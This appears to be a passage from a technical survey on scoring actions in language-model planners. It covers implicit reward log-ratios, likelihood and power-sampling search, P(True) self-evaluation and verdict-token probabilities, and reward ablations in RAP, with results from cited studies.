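β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

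V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so the log-ratio on the left ranks actions exactly by their value. The log-probability alone has an extra term:

β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) + β log π_ref(a | s)

The extra term measures how likely the action was before the training. It is harmless if the reference policy gives all the candidates the same probability. Otherwise it can reverse the order, as in this example with two actions:

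| Action | Reference probability | Q/β | Trained probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0 | 0.77 | −0.16 |
| Better | 0.10 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.84 |

The trained probabilities are 0.90 × e⁰ = 0.90 and 0.10 × e¹ = 0.27, each divided by their total of 1.17, which gives 0.77 and 0.23. Training has more than doubled the probability of the better action, but the common one is still over three times as likely. The log-ratio is higher for the better action, by exactly the difference in Q/β. The better action would also become the more likely one only if its Q/β exceeded the common action's by more than log(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. The trained probabilities are the best possible given the penalty, so the common action's higher probability does not mean that training failed.

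The relation also holds at each step of a longer task, provided that Q counts later rewards and later penalties. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, show that the log-ratio for one token, multiplied by β, equals

r(s, a) + V(next state) − V(s)

When a program adds up these log-ratios along a plan, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the plan's total reward minus the value of the starting state. All the plans share that starting value, so a planner can use the sum to rank whole plans by reward.

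All of this describes an ideally trained policy, which real training only approximates. A model trained only to predict text has no reference policy to divide by. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some reward, but that includes models that plan badly, so the proof doesn't show that the reward is related to the planner's goal.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for competing wordings by subtracting a text's log-probability under a neutral prompt. The resulting difference is similar in form to the log-ratio, but no training has made it equal to Q − V.

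### Language models as implicit reward models

Because of this relation, a trained model and its reference together form an implicit reward model, which scores a text by β times the log-ratio. It is useful because it can score single steps that nobody has labelled. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains the ratio only on whether whole answers are right, then uses it to compute a reward for each step. On the MATH test of competition problems, these rewards beat the baselines, and adding step labels to the training brought no further improvement. *AgentRM* (2025) uses the same construction for the actions of agents.

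*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of scorer with an explicit reward model, which adds a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a response into a number. Both kinds were trained from the same language models on the same pairs of better and worse responses.

In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and responses that agreed counted as better than those that disagreed. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right in only about 2 per cent of cases. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the implicit models were almost always ranking the worse response higher.

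Their analysis of the training explains how this can happen. An implicit model raises the reward of a response by making its particular tokens more likely, which can take probability away from other tokens that would fit in the same places, often including those of a paraphrase. Competition between wordings, which distorts the plain intuition score, can therefore distort the trained log-ratio too.

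The result was less extreme with ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat and tested them on new responses. The implicit versions tended to do worse on paraphrased or translated responses, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. A planner would avoid the worst of the drop on reworded responses if it used a fixed wording for each move instead of letting the model phrase its own steps.

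They also tested whether implicit models do badly because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every node of a network once and return to the start. A small implicit model ranked 99.3 per cent of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit one, yet failed to generate a single correct cycle. To rank a correct answer first, training only has to raise its probability by some fixed factor compared with the reference, and an answer that starts at one in a trillion is still very unlikely to be generated after a hundredfold rise.

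All of these scorers had learned from examples of better and worse responses, so the experiments don't measure how well the raw log-probability of an ordinary model ranks actions.

### Searching for the most probable plan

A planner whose only reward is the intuition score searches for the most probable plan, which favours short plans. If one plan has two steps that score −1.0 each and another has four steps that score −0.6 each, the totals are −2.0 and −2.4. The planner chooses the two-step plan, even though each of its steps is less likely than any step in the longer plan.

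Taking the mean per step reverses the order, to −1.0 and −0.6, but rewards padding. Suppose someone adds two pointless steps to the two-step plan, picking up a block and putting it straight back, and these are so predictable that each scores −0.1. The padded plan then has a mean of −0.55, higher than either of the others.

Machine translation researchers encountered this problem years before anyone planned with language models. A translation model also assigns probabilities to text one token at a time, and researchers usually used beam search to look for a likely output. Checking every possible output seemed infeasible. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to search all of them. Adding a token can only lower a translation's total log-probability, so a program can drop any partial translation whose total has fallen below that of a finished one.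 They used this method to find the most likely German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences.

| Search | BLEU | Likeliest output missed | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 kept | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the translation model's most likely output was an empty text. Beam search gave good translations only because it usually failed to find the most likely output.

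An empty translation can be more likely than a good one. A good translation of twenty words, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. An empty translation has only one token, which marks the end, so its probability is higher if the model gives that token 0.02 at the start, which looks like a tiny error. The problem gets worse with longer sentences, and for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens the most likely translation was empty.

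Forbidding very short outputs did not help much, because the most likely translations then tended to be only a little longer than the minimum. Dividing each translation's log-probability by its length brought the lengths back to normal. But on the part of the test set where Stahlberg and Byrne tried this, exact search with the division still scored lower than plain beam search without it, with a BLEU score of 36.4 against 37.0.

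A planner that accepts only plans that reach the goal can't return an empty plan, so it has some protection against stopping too early that translation lacks. SayCan had no such check, and it often stopped too early on long instructions.

A wide search can favour flaws other than brevity. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model on human preferences to summarise Reddit posts, then used beam search to generate summaries. With five beams, the model's summaries won 10 to 15 per cent more often against the summaries that people had preferred. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became far too long.

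### When likelier answers are better

In tests of reasoning, choosing the likeliest of several answers often gives better results, so likely texts there tend to be better than unlikely ones. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards outputs it already scores highly. The simplest version samples fifty answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest total log-probability.

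This beat taking a single random answer for every combination of model and task they tried. It also beat greedy decoding on every task for at least one model, though not for every model. In every combination, correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones. Training a small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, on the selected answers raised accuracy over greedy decoding by 19 per cent on MATH, but by less than 2 per cent on easier school problems.

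Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. Huang and colleagues give two reasons: some models were too weak for their probabilities to be informative, and in other cases the most likely answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Dividing by length or taking the most common final answer usually gave larger gains.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) pursues the same idea without keeping only the most likely answer. Its method, power sampling, aims to draw each text with a probability proportional to p(text)^α, where α is greater than one. This makes likely texts even more likely, but less likely ones can still be drawn.

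Power sampling raises the probability of a whole plan to a power α. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model's output less random, instead raises the probability of each next token to a power separately. The two methods can favour different first moves. Suppose that one plan starts by moving yellow and has a probability of 0.40, while three plans start by moving red and have a probability of 0.20 each. With α = 2, power sampling gives yellow a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and red a weight of 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, so yellow is the likelier first move. Low temperature adds up the probabilities of the plans that start with each move before squaring, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 for yellow and 0.60² = 0.36 for red, so red is likelier even though the single likeliest plan starts with yellow.

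Nobody can compute the exact power distribution, because it would require a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by writing an answer in blocks. After each block, the program repeatedly picks a random point in the text, rewrites everything from there, and uses the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. This takes nearly nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

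Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning on similar problems reached 78.5 per cent, so power sampling came close without any training or checking of answers. Low temperature alone achieved more than three quarters of power sampling's gain, reaching 69.0 per cent. On a programming test, power sampling scored 57.3 per cent and the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics scored 53.7.

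Later work made the method faster. The algorithm in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) cuts the delay more than tenfold, and *Power-SMC* (2026) runs nearly as fast as ordinary generation by extending several candidates in parallel.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation for these gains. They argue that the samplers never get near the power distribution in a realistic amount of time and in effect just search for likely text. To test this, they wrote a plain likelihood search that extends sixteen answers at once, and after every 64 tokens keeps the four likeliest and copies them. They also trained models to match the power distribution directly. These are the percentages of correct answers on the same 500 problems, with α = 4:

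| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, text prediction only | Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Plain likelihood search | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| Trained to match the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 |

The plain search did about as well as Power-SMC, which supports their explanation. The collapse in the last row resembles the empty translations, because the first model's answers became far too short as it came closer to the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers avoid this because they don't reach their target. Other training can keep most of the gain, though. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), sampling with sixteen candidates raised an untrained model's score by 12.4 points, and a trained model gained 11.6 of those points with a single answer.

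Talwar and colleagues also connect power sampling to the formula for a trained policy. If the reward is β(α − 1) times the reference's own log-probability, then

π_ref × exp( (α − 1) log π_ref ) = π_ref^α

which, after normalising, is the power distribution. Ordinary sampling corresponds to α = 1. As α grows, the probability concentrates on the single likeliest text, which is what exact search returns. Karan and Du got their best results at α = 4 and remark that maximising likelihood outright is not necessarily best for reasoning.

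The gains from sharpening are therefore compatible with the failures in translation. The model had sampled all fifty answers in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so most were probably on topic and of a reasonable length. Likelihood can help to choose among such answers, even if the most likely of all possible texts is useless. This is a reason for a planner to use the score on a limited set of sensible plans. It is weaker evidence about single moves, because these experiments mostly ranked whole or partial answers to questions.

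### Using likelihood as a prior

A planner can also use likelihood as a prior instead of a reward. A common way to do this in Monte Carlo tree search is the PUCT rule, known from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. At each state, the search takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(a | s) × √N(s) / ( 1 + N(s, a) )

The symbols mean the same as in the UCT formula, with c as the weight. The formula adds the prior P(a | s), which here is the language model's probability for the action, normalised over the candidates. A likely action gets a larger bonus, but the bonus shrinks each time the search visits that action.

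Suppose the priors are the reference probabilities from the earlier example, 0.90 for the common action and 0.10 for the better one. Both value estimates start at zero, c is 1, and the common action is always worth 0 and the better one 1. After nine visits, all to the common action, its bonus is 0.90 × 3 / 10 = 0.27, while the untried action's bonus is 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. The search therefore tries the better action next, which raises that action's total to about 1.16, against 0.28 for the common one.

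With equal priors, the search would have tried the better action on the second visit, so the misleading prior delayed it by eight visits. The prior did not change Q, and a planner that picks its final plan by Q or by total reward would still choose the better action. If the log-probabilities were rewards instead, the common action would get −0.11 and the better one −2.30. That difference of 2.2 would stay in the plans' totals however long the search ran, and the planner would choose the better action only if other rewards made up for it.

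This protection requires enough rounds. If the better action had a prior of 0.01 and the common one 0.99, the search would need about a hundred visits before trying the better action, but Hao and colleagues' planner stopped after ten or twenty rounds. The prior also affects the result if the planner returns the most visited path instead of the one with the highest reward. PUCT can correct a bad prior only if Q is informative, so the planner still needs a reward from another source, such as a count of the goal conditions met, an external verifier, or the model's answer when asked about the action.

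## Scoring an action by asking the model whether it is good

The self-evaluation score is the probability that the model answers a question about a proposed action with an approving word:

p("Yes" | prompt, state, action, question)

The action is part of the context, so its length doesn't directly lower its score, although its wording can still influence the answer. The program ends the prompt where the answer would begin, and the model doesn't have to write anything.

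The approving word can vary. RAP uses "Yes", but in their later experiments with LLM Reasoners, Hao and colleagues read the probability of "good".

### What the question asks

A step can be good in several senses. Take a word problem in which Ali has four $10 bills and six $20 bills and gives half of the money to his sister, and the planner has to find out how much she gets. Two possible steps are:

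| Step | Correct? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Ali has 4 × 10 + 6 × 20 = 150 dollars. | No | Yes |
| Ali has 4 + 6 = 10 bills. | Yes | No |

Working out the total is useful, but the total should be 160. The number of bills is correct but doesn't help solve the problem. A planner that scores steps only on correctness will choose to count the bills. Scoring only on usefulness will select the wrong total, which leads to the answer that the sister gets 75 dollars instead of 80.

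In RAP's mathematical tasks, Hao and colleagues asked the model whether a sub-question was helpful and used agreement among sampled answers to judge correctness. For logical puzzles, they asked the model about the quality of the reasoning step and included a few labelled examples in the prompt to show what a good step looks like.

A planner can also ask the model whether the goal is still within reach. If the task is to make 24 from 2, 3 and 4, using each number once, the step 2 + 3 = 5 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 5 and 4, and no operation on those gives 24. In Blocksworld this question is useless because the hand can undo any move, so the right answer is always "Yes". The planner would have to ask whether a move brings the goal closer. That is almost a question about the move's value, and to answer it reliably the model must do some of the planning meant for the search.

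### P(True)

The method draws heavily on research into whether language models can recognise their own mistakes. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, copied the answer into a second prompt, and asked the model whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They called the probability the model gave to "True" P(True).

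They tested four models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction. The tasks were trivia, filling in a missing word, arithmetic, school mathematics (the GSM8K test) and programming.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first tested models on answers from existing multiple-choice tests, half of them right and half wrong. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident near 0 and 1. It had more trouble judging its own answers. With a fixed prompt of six general examples, P(True), the probability the model gave that an answer was true, was poorly calibrated. It was often near 50 per cent, but in arithmetic it was above 50 per cent for almost every answer, including the wrong ones. Putting twenty worked examples from the same task into the prompt made the calibration reasonable. The extra examples did much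 less to help the model tell right answers from wrong ones, so they would help a planner that rejects steps below a fixed threshold more than one that only ranks them.

Self-evaluation improved with model size on almost every task. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. On the harder tasks, small models could sometimes be well calibrated just by giving every answer a low score, because nearly all their answers were wrong.

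Kadavath and colleagues also had the models judge one another's answers, and found that smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge. So when a planner uses the same model to propose actions and to judge them, as the model improves, its mistakes also become harder to spot.

Showing the model several of its own answers before asking it to judge one improved self-evaluation significantly on all the short-answer tasks, but less on programming and school mathematics, where answers are long. For example, before judging "James Monroe" as the third president of the United States, the model saw five sampled answers: Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington. One possible reason for the difference is that repetition of a short answer is evidence that it is right, while two long solutions rarely match word for word. A planner could show the model all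 the legal moves before asking about one of them, though Kadavath and colleagues did not test this.

These results are from 2022, and the calibration of a model that has gone through post-training can be quite different.

### From probabilities to a score

The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rarely add up to one, because the model also gives some probability to other tokens. A program can use the probability of "Yes" as it is, or normalise it:

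p(Yes) / ( p(Yes) + p(No) )

The choice can change the ranking, as in this invented case:

| Step | p(Yes) | p(No) | Other tokens | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

Step A has the higher raw score, but step B has the higher normalised score. Which ranking is better depends on the other tokens. If most of B's 0.24 is on "It", starting "It depends", B deserves its lower raw score. If most of it is on "yes" without a capital, B's raw score is too low. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) avoids the second problem by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict before normalising. Some commercial services return probabilities for only the twenty most likely tokens, so a rare "No" may be missing.

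When each verdict is a single token, normalising leaves only the difference between the two numbers, z, that the model computes for those tokens before the softmax:

log( p(Yes) / p(No) ) = z(Yes) − z(No)

This quantity, the log-odds, is 2.8 for step A and 3.6 for step B. It ranks steps in the same order as the normalised probability but spreads out scores close to one, so the gap between A and B grows from 0.03 to 0.8.

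A bias towards "Yes" crowds the scores together near 1. Suppose that two steps should have log-odds of −0.5 and 0.5, or probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62, but the model adds 3 to both because it tends to answer "Yes" whatever the step. The probabilities become 0.92 and 0.97. Their order is unchanged, but both steps now pass any ordinary threshold, and the search hardly distinguishes between them. A bias that is stronger for some steps than for others can also reverse the order. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible. Their six-example prompt had three true and three false answers, so the examples themselves did not favour either verdict.

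When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model tended not to choose it. This is a reason to ask about each move separately, since asking "which of these moves is good, if any?" may produce a recommendation even when all of them are bad.

Normalising also hides how little probability the two words had. "Yes" at 0.003 and "No" at 0.001 give a score of 0.75, although the model would almost certainly have begun its answer some other way. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often this happens when a model has to say which of two responses is better. They showed each pair in both orders and asked for exactly one character. With the labels X and Y, the most likely first token from one model, Qwen3-8B, was a label in both orders for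 only 50.6 per cent of the pairs in a difficult test. Changing the labels to 1 and 2 raised this to 67.6 per cent. With X and Y on an easier test, the figure was 100 per cent.

For the other pairs, a program can still compare the probabilities of the two labels, but the result depends mostly on the order of the options. Across 924 such pairs, this method chose the same position in both orders 89.7 per cent of the time, almost always the first, compared with 47.5 per cent when the models wrote out their answers. Accuracy differed much less, by under one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, because the models were close to guessing on these pairs with either method.

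When a planner asks the model about one step at a time, the model cannot favour the step listed first. It might still favour the first-listed verdict, such as "True" in "(A) True, (B) False", though Villuri and colleagues did not test for this. A simple precaution is to check the sum of the two verdicts' probabilities before trusting the score.

### Verdicts after written reasoning

If the model answers with only a one-token verdict, it can't write out any reasoning. Deciding whether unstacking a block brings the goal closer may require working out several moves ahead, and the model can do this in writing before it gives its verdict.

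In 2024, Hao and colleagues had GPT-4 check solutions to six kinds of reasoning problem step by step. Its verdicts were right 65 per cent of the time on average without written reasoning and 81 per cent with it. Written reasoning raised accuracy most on word sorting, from 33 to 86 per cent, but lowered it on GSM8K, from 85 to 78 per cent.

More recent results are also mixed. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, had open models of up to 14 billion parameters judge solutions from eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Thirteen of the models gave verdicts both within 10 tokens and after reasoning for up to 8,192 tokens. These are the percentages of correct verdicts for four of them:

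| Judge | Up to 10 tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5 | 86.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 65.5 |

Eight of the thirteen models did better with quick verdicts in mathematics, while eight did better with the longer limit in general reasoning. Qwen3-4B's average barely changed, but its accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, rose from 71.4 to 94.6 per cent.

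The judges in this experiment had the reference answer, so judging a mathematics answer often took little more than comparing two numbers. A planner has no reference answer, so quick verdicts may do worse in planning than they did here, especially on calculations.

Short verdicts use far fewer tokens, though. A search with ten rounds, four steps per round and five candidates per step needs 200 verdicts. With a limit of 10 tokens per verdict, the search uses at most 2,000 tokens for judging. With a limit of 8,192, it could use 1.6 million, although a judge may not reach its limit every time.

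A program can also have the model write out an answer only when that seems necessary. Villuri and colleagues accepted the first token if it was a verdict and otherwise let the model write out an answer, which avoided 85.5 per cent of the writing. This method misreads a few answers, because a model sometimes opens with one verdict and then reaches the other. In the four models they checked, this happened in 0 to 5.5 per cent of the answers that opened with a verdict.

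Written reasoning also changes what the probability of the verdict means. The overall probability of "Yes" is an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

p(Yes) = Σ p(reasoning) × p(Yes | reasoning)

Once the model has written that a step is wrong, it will almost certainly answer "No". The probability of "No" after one piece of reasoning is therefore close to 0 or 1, even if another attempt would have reached the opposite conclusion. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to tell from the verdict token whether a judge had come close to a different verdict. This failed because the judge had to give its reasons first, so the token only repeated a decision already in the text.

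A planner can estimate the whole sum by sampling several pieces of reasoning and taking the share that end in "Yes". Sampling is wasteful for one-token verdicts, because a single pass gives the exact probability. To distinguish a step with a true score of 0.94 from one with 0.97, a planner would need about 380 samples of each before the gap was twice its standard error.

A single sampled verdict is even cruder, because the score can only be "Yes" or "No" and most comparisons end in ties. Gulati and Wunder therefore used the normalised probability when they had three open models judge their own answers to mathematical problems. This probability was higher for the correct answer than for the wrong one in 70 to 87 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and the test.

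They also trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations just before it gave its verdict. The classifier ranked answers better than the verdict probability did in five of six combinations of model and test, so the activations contain information about correctness that the verdict probability doesn't capture. But the classifier needs labelled answers, and when it was trained on one test and used on the other, the verdict probability ranked answers better in five of six cases.

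### Ratings instead of "Yes" and "No"

A planner can prompt the model for a rating, say from 1 to 5, instead of a yes-or-no answer. If it uses only the rating the model writes, many steps will tie. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to a rating of 4 and 0.4 to a rating of 3 for one step, and 0.6 to a 4 and 0.4 to a 5 for another. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted average is 3.6 for the first step and 4.4 for the second.

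*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the weighted average with the most likely rating in models that judge other models' responses. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges used the average to score responses one at a time or in pairs, they did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. This fits the account in *Cherry-pick Override*, since averaging adds little if reasoning settles the rating before the model writes it.

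The weighted average requires token probabilities, which the services for many of the strongest models do not provide. With those models, a planner has to use written ratings or votes instead.

### Combining usefulness and correctness

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *VReST*, built a planner that asks two questions about every step. It solves mathematical problems about pictures and charts with Monte Carlo tree search, and each step consists of a sub-question and its answer. One prompt asks whether all the sub-questions so far are useful, and another asks whether the latest answer is correct. The score is the geometric mean of the two probabilities of "Yes":

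√( p(Yes | useful?) × p(Yes | correct?) )

The geometric mean is low whenever either probability is low. Suppose the wrong total in Ali's problem gets 0.9 for usefulness and 0.1 for correctness, while the right total gets 0.45 for both. The ordinary average is 0.50 for the wrong total and 0.45 for the right one, which would rank the wrong total first. The geometric means are 0.30 and 0.45, which ranks the right total first.

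The usefulness question covers the whole path, so one pointless sub-question can lower the score of every later step. VReST doesn't normalise the probabilities, so any probability the model gives to starting its answer with something other than "Yes" also lowers the step's score. VReST scores a whole path by averaging the scores of its steps, as RAP does in mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues used one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, for both the steps and the scores, with ten rounds of search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests:

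| Method | MathVista | MATH-Vision | CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 54.6 | 14.5 | 27.3 |
| Vote over several chains of thought | 62.3 | 21.7 | 30.9 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 60.2 | 20.4 | 32.1 |
| VReST, highest-scoring path | 64.5 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| VReST, vote over paths | 65.4 | 28.3 | 38.1 |

Much of the improvement over a single chain of thought also came from simple voting, which uses no self-evaluation. The highest-scoring path beat simple voting by 2 to 5 points. The gap was widest on MATH-Vision, where it was about 15 questions out of roughly 300. Voting over VReST's own paths did better than taking the highest-scoring one, by 5 points on CharXiv, so the highest-scoring path was often not the best choice. Zhang and colleagues warn that the model's biases as a judge can affect the search, and they tested only this one model.

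### Asking about the outcome

In all of these designs the model has to judge what is good. A designer can instead decide what would count as a good outcome and ask the model only whether it will happen. Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, do this for simulated robot arms. Their model takes an image of the scene, a proposed sequence of arm movements and a question about the situation afterwards, such as whether the gripper will be touching the block. The designer supplies the desired answers and a weight for each question. The value of a sequence is then

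Σ weight × p(desired answer | image, movements, question)

where the sum runs over the questions. The same model acts as the world model and the judge, and it never has to describe or draw the predicted scene.

A variant favours sequences that succeed early. It splits each sequence into chunks, applies the questions to the sequence so far after each chunk, and adds up the results. Suppose the probabilities of touching the block after each of four chunks are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 for one sequence and 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 for another. The two tie on the basic score, which uses only the final probability, but their sums are 1.5 and 2.7. Berg and colleagues found that this variant led to better performance.

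Unlike the other judges in this section, this model was trained specifically to answer its questions. Berg and colleagues started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on recorded movements paired with questions and answers that a program derived from the simulator. Most blocks start apart, so the true answer to "are these two touching?" is usually "no". To keep the model from learning to answer "no" by default, they balanced the answers to each type of question.

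For simple tasks, the planner samples many sequences, shifts its sampling towards those with high scores, and repeats. This method succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of trials of reaching for an object or separating blocks. Harder tasks would need too many samples, so for those the planner starts with a sequence proposed by a separate policy and improves it by gradient ascent. This works because robot movements are lists of numbers, so a program can compute how a small change to each number would affect the score. A program cannot adjust a choice between two Blocksworld moves in this way.

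Gradient ascent raised the average success rate from 14.4 to 81.6 per cent in one simulated environment and from 45.3 to 76.0 per cent in another. The method also beat a planner that generated a video of the future and then had a model answer questions about it. The planning score was the probability of an answer from a model trained on actual outcomes, so these gains don't show how well an ordinary model's opinion would work. The method also takes a lot of preparation. Berg and colleagues wrote the questions and weights for each task by hand, and the training answers relied on exact object positions, which are hard to obtain outside a simulator. In a preliminary test, existing vision-language models answered such questions from images with 87 to 92 per cent accuracy, so they might eventually supply the training answers instead.

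## Combining the scores in a search, and what removing each one does

A planner that uses several scores must combine them into one number before it can compare steps. RAP adds its scores in Blocksworld and multiplies them in mathematics. Hao and colleagues also ran the planner with some scores removed, which reveals more about each score than the overall success rates do.

### Adding and multiplying scores

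In Blocksworld, the reward for a move is a weighted sum:

r = α × log p(move) + (1 − α) × g

Here g is the share of the goal's conditions that hold after the move, or a very large number once they all hold. The Blocksworld example in the LLM Reasoners library sets α to 0.5 and gives 100 for reaching the goal.

With these settings, partial progress adds at most 0.5 to the reward, because g stays below 1 until the goal is complete. A move that is 2.7 times as likely as another also gains 0.5 over it, because its log-probability is one unit higher. That is not a large difference for a language model. The table shows three invented moves and a goal with two conditions.

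| Move | Log-probability | Conditions met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0 of 2 | −0.50 |
| B | −2.0 | 1 of 2 | −0.75 |
| C | −6.0 | 2 of 2 | 47.00 |

Move A scores higher than move B, although only B meets a goal condition. Move C is very unlikely, but it scores by far the highest because it completes the goal. So the likelihood mostly determines which moves the search explores, partial progress decides between moves with similar likelihoods, and the large reward for completing the goal makes the planner return a finished plan if it has found one.

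The small weight on partial progress may be helpful. In one of Hao and colleagues' examples, meeting the second of two conditions first got in the way of meeting the other. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model made this mistake and failed. RAP also made it in its first rounds, but then tried other paths and found a correct plan. A larger weight on partial progress would have increased the reward for the mistake.

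In mathematics, the reward is a weighted geometric mean:

r = u^α × c^(1 − α)

where u is the probability that the model calls a sub-question helpful, and c is the share of sampled answers that agree. Both lie between 0 and 1. Doubling one of them for every candidate would not change the ranking, so a difference in average size does no harm here. A difference in spread still matters. Suppose one sub-question has u = 0.97 and c = 0.6, another has u = 0.92 and c = 0.7, and α is 0.5. The rewards are 0.76 and 0.80, so the second wins. If a bias towards "Yes" crowds the values of u together, c makes most of the decisions whatever the exponents say.

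RAP leaves c out during simulation, where computing it for four candidate sub-questions with ten sampled answers each would require generating forty answers to choose one step. Instead, RAP chooses these steps by the self-evaluation score alone, which needs only four passes, one per candidate. RAP also uses this score as the prior for untried actions, so self-evaluation has more influence on the search than its exponent alone would give it.

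### Removing scores in Blocksworld

Hao and colleagues first tested RAP with LLaMA-33B on 30 problems that need two moves, 57 that need four and 114 that need six. These are the percentages solved:

| Planner | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Chain-of-thought, any of 10 plans correct | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Chain-of-thought with GPT-4 | 50 | 63 | 40 |
| RAP, 10 rounds | 100 | 86 | 26 |
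| RAP, 20 rounds | 100 | 88 | 42 |

RAP gets several tries, so the second row shows LLaMA-33B with ten independent attempts for comparison. The extra attempts hardly helped, which means RAP's gain did not come from the number of attempts alone.

They then ran the planner with six combinations of rewards.

| Likelihood | Goal progress | Self-evaluation | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 88% |
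| Yes | Yes | Yes | 91% |
| Yes | No | No | 46% |
| No | Yes | No | 21% |
| No | No | Yes | 14% |
| No | No | No | 2% |

The most informative comparison is between the 21 per cent success rate with goal progress alone and the 88 per cent rate with the likelihood added. In both cases the planner received the large reward for reaching the goal, so it would normally have returned any complete plan it found. With goal progress alone, it seldom found one. The 67-point increase is good evidence that the likelihood guided the search towards working plans.

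The 46 per cent for likelihood alone is harder to interpret. Without the goal reward, a plan doesn't score higher for working, so the planner may have found working plans in more than 46 per cent of the problems but sometimes returned plans that didn't work. Removing "goal progress" removes both the count of conditions met and the large final reward, so the table can't show which of the two caused the difference between 46 and 88 per cent.

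Self-evaluation did worst of the three scores on its own and added only 3 points when combined with the other two. But the table omits two of the eight possible combinations. One is self-evaluation with goal progress, which would have allowed a fair comparison with the 88 per cent for likelihood with goal progress. The other is likelihood with self-evaluation, which would have shown how well the model's own two scores work without help from the designer.

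Hao and colleagues don't say which problems this table covers or give error bars. The 88 per cent matches RAP's result on four-move problems with twenty rounds, and all six percentages are whole numbers of problems out of 57. If the table covers those problems, self-evaluation raised the number solved from 50 to 52, which could easily be chance. Self-evaluation alone and goal progress alone would differ by four problems, and the 21 and 88 per cent results would differ by 38, far too many to be chance.

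The test was also easy for the scores in one respect, because a program listed the legal moves and the likelihood was only needed to rank them. There were often just two or three.

### Removing scores in mathematics

The second ablation used the first 300 problems of GSM8K, the test of school mathematics. Hao and colleagues always included agreement among sampled answers in the reward and added one of the other scores to it. The last column gives the accuracy when the planner combines the answers from all ten rounds instead of taking the answer from the path with the highest reward.

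| Reward | 1 round | 10 rounds | 10 rounds, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 35.0% | 44.7% | 49.0% |
| Agreement and self-evaluation | 41.0% | 45.0% | 50.3% |
| Agreement and likelihood | 37.3% | 42.3% | 44.3% |

Self-evaluation gave the best result in every column, but its advantage over agreement alone shrank from 18 problems after one round to one problem after ten. This fits how the search uses self-evaluation, which is to choose which steps to try first. With only one round, the planner can't recover from a poor first choice, but with ten it can. Hao and colleagues describe self-evaluation as an effective prior for exploration that takes little compute, and these figures support its use as a prior better than its use as a reward.

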